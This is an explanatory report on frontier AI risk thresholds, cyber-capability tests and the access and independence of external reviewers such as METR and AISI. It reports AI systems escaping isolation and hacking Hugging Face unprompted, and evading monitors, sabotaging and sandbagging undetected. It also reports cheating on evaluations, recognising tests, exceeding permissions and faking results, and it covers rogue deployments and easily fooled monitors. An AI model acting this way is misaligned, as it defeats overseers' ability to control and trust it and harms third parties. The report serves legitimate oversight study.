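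Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. METR's estimate of the pace did not depend on this check, but the result would have shown whether safety research was getting a growing or shrinking share of that computing power as development accelerated.

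### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October. Zinner compared three versions of the filing's paragraph on acceleration. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, the company added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

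In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Anthropic also deleted its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

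A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) had reached a compatible view on 23 September, after testing the model and questioning Anthropic about it. METR found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that it could fully automate AI research.

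The card and the filing can both be right because the card covers what one model can do or has done, while the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects. If the company were progressing at 1.8 times its old pace and expected its next models to raise this to 2.3, it could meet the threshold even though no existing model had doubled its pace. A company's pace also depends on all the models its staff use, so a doubling need not come from any single one.

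Counting expected progress makes the threshold more useful as a warning, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". But a forecast is harder to check than a score. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, so readers cannot tell whether it expected a doubling within weeks or in a year, or whether it could have made the same determination in July.

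### What the determination required

Reaching the threshold brought into effect Anthropic's plans to log its development work, search the logs with AI and carry out ambitious security research, but it did not by itself oblige the company to stop training or releasing models. The searches are meant to catch suspicious behaviour by employees as well as by AI systems. One reason for such monitoring, according to the filing, is that as AI does more of the work, people may lose sight of processes and find them difficult to understand or control.

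The policy also calls for systematic assessments of whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. These would combine adversarial tests with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Anthropic's own testers should become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. Later risk reports must describe progress on these plans, subject to external review.

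Most of these are long projects, so a company could meet the threshold months before finishing them. On 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. On 30 November, it announced a pause on general releases, which went beyond what meeting the threshold required.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind looked for a similar acceleration in October and reported no significant one. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that its internal capability index had risen steadily, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

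AI was therefore writing most of the code at both companies, yet Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled while the other company reported a steady one. Anthropic might use AI better in the parts of research that limit its progress, or it might have started from a slower period. The companies also used different indices, which may explain part of the difference.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark and the October report could both be true, though they are hard to reconcile. AI could be responsible for much of a laboratory's progress without raising the overall pace if progress would otherwise have slowed.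 The gains he meant could also have come after the period the report covered.

If the index stayed steady, Google's models would remain below Google's own acceleration level, no matter how much of the progress came from AI. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, but it is a good reason to ask Google DeepMind for newer figures.

### What METR's reviews changed

METR's first review found a false statement about the survey and an important gap in the argument. By August, Anthropic was publicly estimating how much AI had accelerated its research, a possibility METR had accused it of overlooking. METR may deserve only part of the credit, because Anthropic had added a threshold based on the pace of progress to its policy in February, before the review began.

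METR also revealed that Anthropic's private estimate in August was much closer to two than the published report suggested. Readers could not have learned this from the public version. Without METR, the November determination would have looked like a sudden change, even though Anthropic had been near the threshold for months.

It is unclear whether METR influenced the determination. Three days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold, but METR's team had by then spent eleven weeks discussing the same data with the company's researchers. The two could also have reached similar conclusions from the same evidence.

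METR could not verify the determination itself. It assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October, not how fast it would improve them later. METR saw forecasts for future models, but its report does not disclose them. Outsiders will be able to check part of the forecast once Anthropic publishes scores for those models. If AI has doubled the pace of progress by then, Anthropic will have made two years' worth of ordinary progress for every year outsiders wait.

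## What happened when OpenAI's models reached its highest cyber threshold?

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It released the model two days later. OpenAI had evidence from attacks that Astra had carried out in tests, whereas Anthropic had to rely partly on a forecast when it determined that it had met its AI research threshold. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra and its successor had also broken into the institute's hardest simulated network.

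### What High and Critical require

OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework, under which a model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks that limit how many cyberattacks people can carry out. The danger at this level is mostly a larger number of familiar attacks.

The Critical level concerns a new kind of threat. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- With tools but no human intervention, it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
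- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy for a complete attack on a hardened target.

OpenAI worries that a single person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

A High cyber model needs security controls and protection against misuse, as well as protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework gives examples of suitable safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still planning the revision when Astra arrived.

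### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI was already tightening its security because of an incident involving other models. During internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards, those models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

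After the incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. News of the pause came out alongside news of Astra's abilities, but OpenAI paused because of the incident, not the threshold.

The threshold became relevant on 6 August. After a few days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. But under OpenAI's framework, staff should start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

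OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. On 18 August, it reported that a significant number of tasks were still paused and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. It restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before it formally rated Astra as Critical.

Whether this counts as the promised halt depends on whether the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard. If they did, OpenAI could continue any work that met them. But the company wrote the requirements under time pressure, for a model it already had, and outsiders had no earlier version to compare them with. Outsiders could have held OpenAI to a standard more easily if the company had published it in 2025.

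As a precaution, OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra that involves tools, including use inside the company. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

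### Who made the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members to one-year terms, makes the final decision, and can act without the group's participation. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI may ask independent experts for an opinion, but the framework does not require their agreement. The company therefore rated its own model and judged whether its safeguards were good enough for release.

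OpenAI chose the more demanding rating in this case. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built another version from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them.

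These results mostly concern the first condition for Critical. They show great skill, but the condition refers to "many" systems and the results cover only a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI still had to judge how widely the ability would apply.

The security company Irregular also tested Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite, which leaves some doubt about whether Astra could attack the most difficult targets. However, both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not reflect what is difficult for AI.

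### The safeguards at release

OpenAI planned for the possibility that people might misuse Astra and that Astra might attack something without permission. To limit misuse, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers to detect abuse, and made the model more cautious with accounts that seemed risky. In a set of tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

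If the remaining 8.5% applied independently to each attempt, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting help at least once. A real user's chance would probably be lower, because the other safeguards might block the help or lead OpenAI to ban the account. But the calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone.

OpenAI also limited access to Astra for advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, and planned to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The general version went to selected organisations and then, within days, to paying customers and developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Defenders can use the model to find and fix the same flaws that attackers could use it to find. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported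 that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate defensive work.

OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and behaviour whenever customers use it with tools, to catch unauthorised actions. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed, and it could deliberately underperform in a test without detection. Because of this undetected underperformance, a low score from a similar model would be less reassuring in later threshold checks.

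OpenAI considered Astra its best-aligned model so far. In one test, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. On 28 September, AISI reported that in different simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (software that other people's systems depend on) more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, since a model may stay within limits in one setting and exceed them in another. OpenAI had already added a warning to the system card on 9 September that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish reliability across settings.

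### Zero Energy

AISI published its test of the cyber capability on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. It follows many standard defensive practices, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no weak route deliberately planted for models to find.

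Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the times and costs in the table below.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber rating | High | Critical | Critical |
| Completed runs that compromised the network | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | None succeeded | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
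| Median cost | None succeeded | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours in Constantin's title and cost about $50.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's earlier, weakly defended network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for much longer than it did. Two models now break into that network every time, so AISI can use it to compare the best models only by speed and cost. Lower costs also increase the danger, because an attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-6 Astra.

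Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% lower bound on the success rate of 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. This bound applies only to this network under the test conditions, several of which made the task easier. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly what an attacker with an existing foothold would have, though without login credentials.

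The models had no internet access, which may have made the task harder. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks, which left fewer ways in but less to search. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The next version of Zero Energy will separate the two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it.

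### What the institute confirmed

AISI said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Those results concern the second condition for the rating, a new and complete attack on a hardened target, given a high-level goal. Most of OpenAI's published evidence concerned the first condition, so AISI provided a separate reason for the rating instead of repeating OpenAI's tests. Because either condition is enough, the rating could still hold if one of the two sets of evidence contained an error.

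Someone could still object that an attack is not complete if the attacker starts with a foothold, or that a network without a security team is not hardened. The framework does not define either term precisely enough to settle this. AISI did observe the models doing original research by forming and testing their own hypotheses, which it had not seen in its ranges before. This is good evidence that the models meet the "novel" part of the threshold.

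The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret. Its failures fit OpenAI's High rating, but AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts. If so, Sol may also have met the second condition, and in that case OpenAI would have released it in July with weaker safeguards than a Critical model needs. The test is stronger evidence that the Astra models were above the threshold than that Sol was below it.

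AISI did not judge whether OpenAI had set the threshold in the right place. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to think it was too high for triggering safeguards during development, because OpenAI had not yet rated any model as Critical when its models broke into another company's systems. The damage was far below the framework's definition of severe harm, so the incident does not prove the threshold was wrong. But OpenAI responded by requiring its new monitoring in training and tests with tools for every model at least as capable as Sol, so in practice it began to apply some of its strictest development safeguards below the Critical level.

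AISI's test on Zero Energy also did not assess the safeguards on the released models, because AISI had turned them off. OpenAI said it had tightened safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra before launch and would give a more permissive version only to approved security users. A reviewer would have to attack those protections directly to find out whether they are sufficient.

### A check that arrives after release

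AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, but published the results two weeks after OpenAI's system card of 17 November. For GPT-6 Astra, confirmation was published almost three months after the release. OpenAI may have known some of the results sooner, but until then customers and the public had to decide how far to trust OpenAI's rating without them.

The delay did little harm in this case because OpenAI had already chosen the highest rating. If AISI had disagreed, OpenAI's precautions would probably have been unnecessary. The same delay would matter much more if a developer wrongly rated a model below the threshold, because people could then use a dangerous model for three months without the safeguards it needed. Outside checks before release are therefore most valuable for models that a developer considers safe, though a developer has more reason to invite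 reviewers when it has already found a danger.

When a threshold applies during development, even a check completed on release day comes late. OpenAI needed to know by early August whether Astra required stricter security, and it acted on its own evidence. To help with that decision, an outside reviewer would have had to test the unfinished model inside OpenAI or in a laboratory secure enough to hold it.

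A late check can still have consequences. A company can restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, though it cannot recall copies of weights it has published. The results also show whether the developer's tests were reliable, which helps people judge its verdict on the next model. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions that can test models before release.

### Showing an ability and inferring a speed-up

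AISI was able to test the cyber threshold because it had access to the models and its own network. It gave the models a goal and observed whether they reached it. Another institute with the same access could repeat the runs, fix the setup error or add defenders, and measure how much each change affected the results.

METR had no comparable test for Anthropic's AI research threshold, because nobody can rerun the same year without the models. Its estimate of the speed-up was therefore much less certain than the Astra models' results on Zero Energy, which were the same in every completed run.

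The clear result in cybersecurity, however, shows only what the models can do to one network. Someone must still infer how they would fare against a defended company and how much harm attackers would cause. Anthropic's measure covers the real laboratory that its threshold is about, so it doesn't require extrapolating from a test, but the cause of the change is much harder to identify.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research could in principle be tested more directly, because one way a model could meet it is by performing as a superhuman AI research scientist. Testers could give the model a research problem and assess the result. They would need projects long enough to resemble real research, and judges who could recognise work better than their own.

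## How much can external reviewers see, and how independent are they?

AISI learned as much as it did about the Astra models because it could run them with their cyber safeguards turned off. Reviewers mostly depend on the developer for this kind of access, and the developer often also decides which questions reviewers answer and what they may publish.

### Who does the reviewing

METR, a nonprofit, mostly studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. Apollo Research tests models for deception and charges companies for its evaluations. Specialist firms cover narrower subjects. For example, Nemesys Insights covered weapons for Amazon, and Irregular covered cyberattacks for OpenAI.

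Governments have their own institutes, including AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. These institutes do not need the developers' money, and they can consult intelligence agencies about real attackers. But a government that wants its AI industry to succeed may be reluctant to call a leading product dangerous.

A commercial auditor checks a company against a fixed standard and gives an opinion that others can rely on. Anthropic's yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures is close to this, and some new laws will require independent audits. METR does not offer its work as auditing, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a statement on an online forum, says that METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

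OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of external assessment. In an independent evaluation, reviewers apply their own tests to a model. In a methodology review, they examine how OpenAI tests it. In expert probing, specialists try the model on work they know and fill in a survey. For GPT-5, biologists used a version that answers any request, worked through scenarios of their own, and scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. This is quicker than a controlled study, but the experts have to imagine how a novice would use the answers.

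### What each kind of access allows

Some external reviews don't require the developer's permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR carried out without the companies' involvement. METR worked with the developer on most of its other evaluations. The table is ordered from least access to most.

| What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can judge | What remains uncertain | Example |
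|---|---|---|---|
| Published text | Whether the thresholds and promises are clear | Whether the company keeps them | Stelling and colleagues' grades for frameworks |
| The developer's transcripts and scores | Whether these results support the verdict | Whether other results would change it | METR on Nova 2.0 Lite |
| The released model | What an ordinary user can get from it | What it can do without safeguards | METR on DeepSeek-R1 |
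| A version without safeguards | What a thief or a skilled attacker could get from it | Whether it is holding back | AISI on the Astra models |
| The model's reasoning | Whether it openly plans to cheat or underperform | What it does not write down, and how the developer trained it | METR on GPT-5 |
| Internal data and staff | How the company uses its models and whether its controls work | What the company did not disclose | METR on Anthropic's pace of progress |

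DeepSeek-R1 is a partial exception, because anyone can download its weights and train away its refusals. Reviewers can also have one kind of access without having the kinds listed above it in the table. For example, in autumn 2026 METR saw Anthropic's internal records but did not run the company's unreleased models, so METR knew more about Anthropic's pace than about what its newest model could do.

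Good access does not guarantee a usable measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its raw reasoning visible and also had a version without safeguards. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

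| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Although METR had run the model itself, its conclusion therefore relied partly on the developer's own numbers.

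METR found the obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary evaluation before release cannot distinguish a better-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour better. METR says reviewers would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell the difference.

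### The assurance checklist

A reviewer who can read a model's reasoning still has to take some facts on trust. The developer may have trained the model in a way that taught it to write harmless-looking reasoning, or its staff may know a technique that makes the model much more capable. METR asks the developer to vouch for facts like these in an "assurance checklist", which it first used when it evaluated GPT-5, before OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

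According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR's evaluation took three weeks. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. An AI monitor reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, but people who read the model's reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach accordingly. In one run, it correctly identified the task as METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge, which Amazon also gave its Nova models.

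METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead people strategically about its abilities, or to copy itself and operate outside human control. It expected the same of a better model, as long as that model improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on OpenAI's o3. But METR had not taken rigorous precautions against sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so a sufficiently capable model could have faked the results. METR thought this would have required an unlikely jump in ability, and it used OpenAI's answers to check that there had been none.

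| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI stated, in summary |
|---|---|
| Training had not encouraged the model to hide information or mislead the evaluation | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly pressured the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model's ability to sandbag or sabotage research had not jumped | The measured capabilities fitted the trend, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
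| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting them, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

Several of these statements cover only what OpenAI knew, so they could be honest and still wrong. Their value also depends on how likely a developer with something to hide is to admit it. For example, a reviewer might think there is a 10% chance that the developer has a much better way to draw out a model's abilities. A denial lowers that chance to about 2% if a developer with such a method would disclose it 80% of the time, but only to about 8% if it would disclose it 20% of the time.

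A written denial also puts the developer at risk if it is later exposed as false. That risk is smaller when the public cannot read the exact wording. Sato, who works at METR, wrote in a forum comment that METR's public report omitted details and specific language from the checklist.

METR used a similar checklist for its first review of an Anthropic risk report, but this time it followed up on some of the answers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes interviews with key employees and further written questions. METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of a model. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. A company trying to mislead a reviewer would find it harder to keep its story consistent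 when answering questions like these than when filling in a form.

Even a correct warning about GPT-5 would have come late. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, six days before OpenAI published the system card. METR noted that the best time for precautions against theft or harm inside the company had passed before it received access, so it also tried to judge whether its conclusions would hold for a somewhat stronger model.

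### Checking a method before the results

Reviewers can also examine a test while the developer can still change it. OpenAI invited METR and others to do this in 2025, before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. It planned to train the model further itself, to find out whether someone who downloaded it could bring it to the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Few organisations outside the largest AI companies could repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked the reviewers to improve the method.

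METR (2025) and the other reviewers received a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on a different model, o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b and reported that it had adopted nine of the recommendations. METR counted eight as implemented and one as partly addressed.

One of METR's urgent recommendations was for extra checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in biology protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a model's score on it might decide whether OpenAI rated the model High. An earlier version of the test turned out to have overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

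METR also asked which results would put a model at the High level. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, its reasoning for them, or how it had registered them. METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the model more accurately without knowing what score would count as crossing the threshold.

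OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either domain. In its published statement, METR discusses the method but neither endorses nor disputes that conclusion. OpenAI had not asked METR to judge whether OpenAI's criteria were valid, and METR did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights.

### Inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, covered whole companies instead of a single model at release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how their staff used the models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main question was whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

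METR examined what the agents could do, whether they might try to do it, and whether the companies would stop them. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also studied incidents, some of which the companies had reported only in private. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or make it look finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

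According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI to test the safeguards. He found overly broad permissions, cloud jobs that nobody monitored, and monitors that he could disable or fool with only modest effort. But the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes, and current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

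METR concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. These conclusions depend on how each company monitors its own systems, so no outsider could have reached them by testing the public models.

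METR wrote a private report for each company, and each could then decide which unpublished evidence appeared in the public version. METR (2026) stated that the companies had no editorial control. They therefore could not rewrite its conclusions, but they could withhold evidence that readers needed to check those conclusions.

### Who pays the reviewer

Donors provide most of METR's money. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It also receives funding from AISI and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it cannot take donations made by their employees or at their direction.

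METR's rule on donations used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote on METR's behalf that it was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

AI companies still give METR substantial free use of their models, for its general research as well as for evaluations. If a company withdrew this, METR would have to pay to use its released models and could not buy access to its unreleased ones at any price.

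Apollo Research takes the opposite approach to payment, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should earn a fair market rate, as they do in established industries. It refuses work where the fee depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, and says the payment never depends on what they find.

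These rules prevent a company from buying a particular verdict, but a reviewer that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. An unpaid reviewer may feel the same pressure if it needs to be invited back. METR's work with Anthropic is some evidence that a critical reviewer can keep its access. In May 2026, METR called the company's evidence on automated research inadequate, and by August it was receiving far more internal data. However, Anthropic's policy commits it to outside review in some cases, and a company without such a commitment might have found a friendlier reviewer.

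Reviewers and developers also compete for the same people. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire staff who might otherwise work at AI companies, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) announced that an economist who had most recently worked at OpenAI had joined. Former employees of a developer know where to look for problems, but they may have friends there or hope to return. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments.

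### Reviewing a policy after advising on it

METR has continued to advise companies on their safety frameworks while reviewing their models, as it did with Amazon. A reviewer that advised on a threshold's wording, or failed to object to it at the time, may hesitate to say that the threshold is badly placed.

The conflict of interest is smaller when METR checks only the evidence, because it is then judging whether a model meets the framework's wording. The conflict is hard to avoid while so few people understand both the tests and the policies. A company could reduce it by having one organization advise on the framework and another review models under that framework.

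METR staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A common standard would let readers compare reviews more easily, though this one would also cover METR itself.

### Who sets the scope

OpenAI's guidelines for the gpt-oss review admitted only recommendations relevant to catastrophic risk that the company could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. The final version dropped an earlier invitation to suggest safeguards. The time limit kept the advice practical, but it also excluded recommendations to address any flaw in the method that would take longer to fix, however serious.

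OpenAI also limited the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They wrote 91 pages about that week, which included many of the key events. For the full account of what happened before and after, the public had to rely on OpenAI's own 37-page report.

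METR has asked for much broader powers in such cases. It had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data, so that they can look for the cause of the behaviour as well as describe it.

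### Why developers keep evidence secret

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything they show a reviewer. In its 2025 risk report, Anthropic removed details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models and how successive models differ. It said publishing them could help people misuse AI or reveal commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the details would plausibly have benefited competitors.

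Sharing secrets with external reviewers also creates more places where attackers could steal them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to a small group within METR. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models in 2026 and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

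In 2025, Anthropic tried a compromise by showing METR a report with and without its redactions and asking for a public opinion on them. METR was to assess what kind of information was missing, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the balance with the public interest was reasonable, and whether anything removed affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small and justified. It recommended that Anthropic summarise some evidence about how much its models had improved, and Anthropic did so. Readers still could not see the missing details, but an outside reviewer had told them that the public version was not misleading.

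A company can avoid external review of its redactions by leaving the evidence out of the report in the first place. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on unpublished tests and monitoring, but it contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### Who may publish

OpenAI's assessors sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its review of GPT-5.6 Sol only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of that check. But METR disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on unpublished information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation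 as robust formal oversight.

OpenAI did use its power of approval in the gpt-oss review. METR had mentioned differences between the draft and published versions of OpenAI's paper when describing how OpenAI responded to METR's request for clear criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers drafts confidential. METR complied and disclosed the edit. The edit did not affect METR's conclusions, but it removed some evidence of how OpenAI's account of its thresholds had changed.

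OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with external assessors. One makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor could not have published them on its own. Another lets researchers publish noncommercial work based on the public version of a model, but requires OpenAI's written approval for results from any other version. OpenAI could therefore keep results from testing a version without safeguards private, even after releasing the model.

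Under the same excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to Astra in 13 months, so the company might have replaced a model more than once before a reviewer could publish a blocked finding about it.

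## What does the law require, and who checks compliance?

California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. In all four places, developers still set their own thresholds. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors, but the auditors will check only whether developers followed their frameworks. The EU is the only one of the four where a public authority can act if it judges a framework too weak.

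| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have thresholds? | It must publish its approach to them | It must publish in detail how it handles them | It must publish its approach to them | Yes, as measurable risk tiers |
| Who sets them? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who checks whether a model has crossed one? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer and, with exceptions, independent evaluators |
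| Who audits compliance with the framework? | No required auditor | No required auditor | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The developer, under the Commission's supervision |
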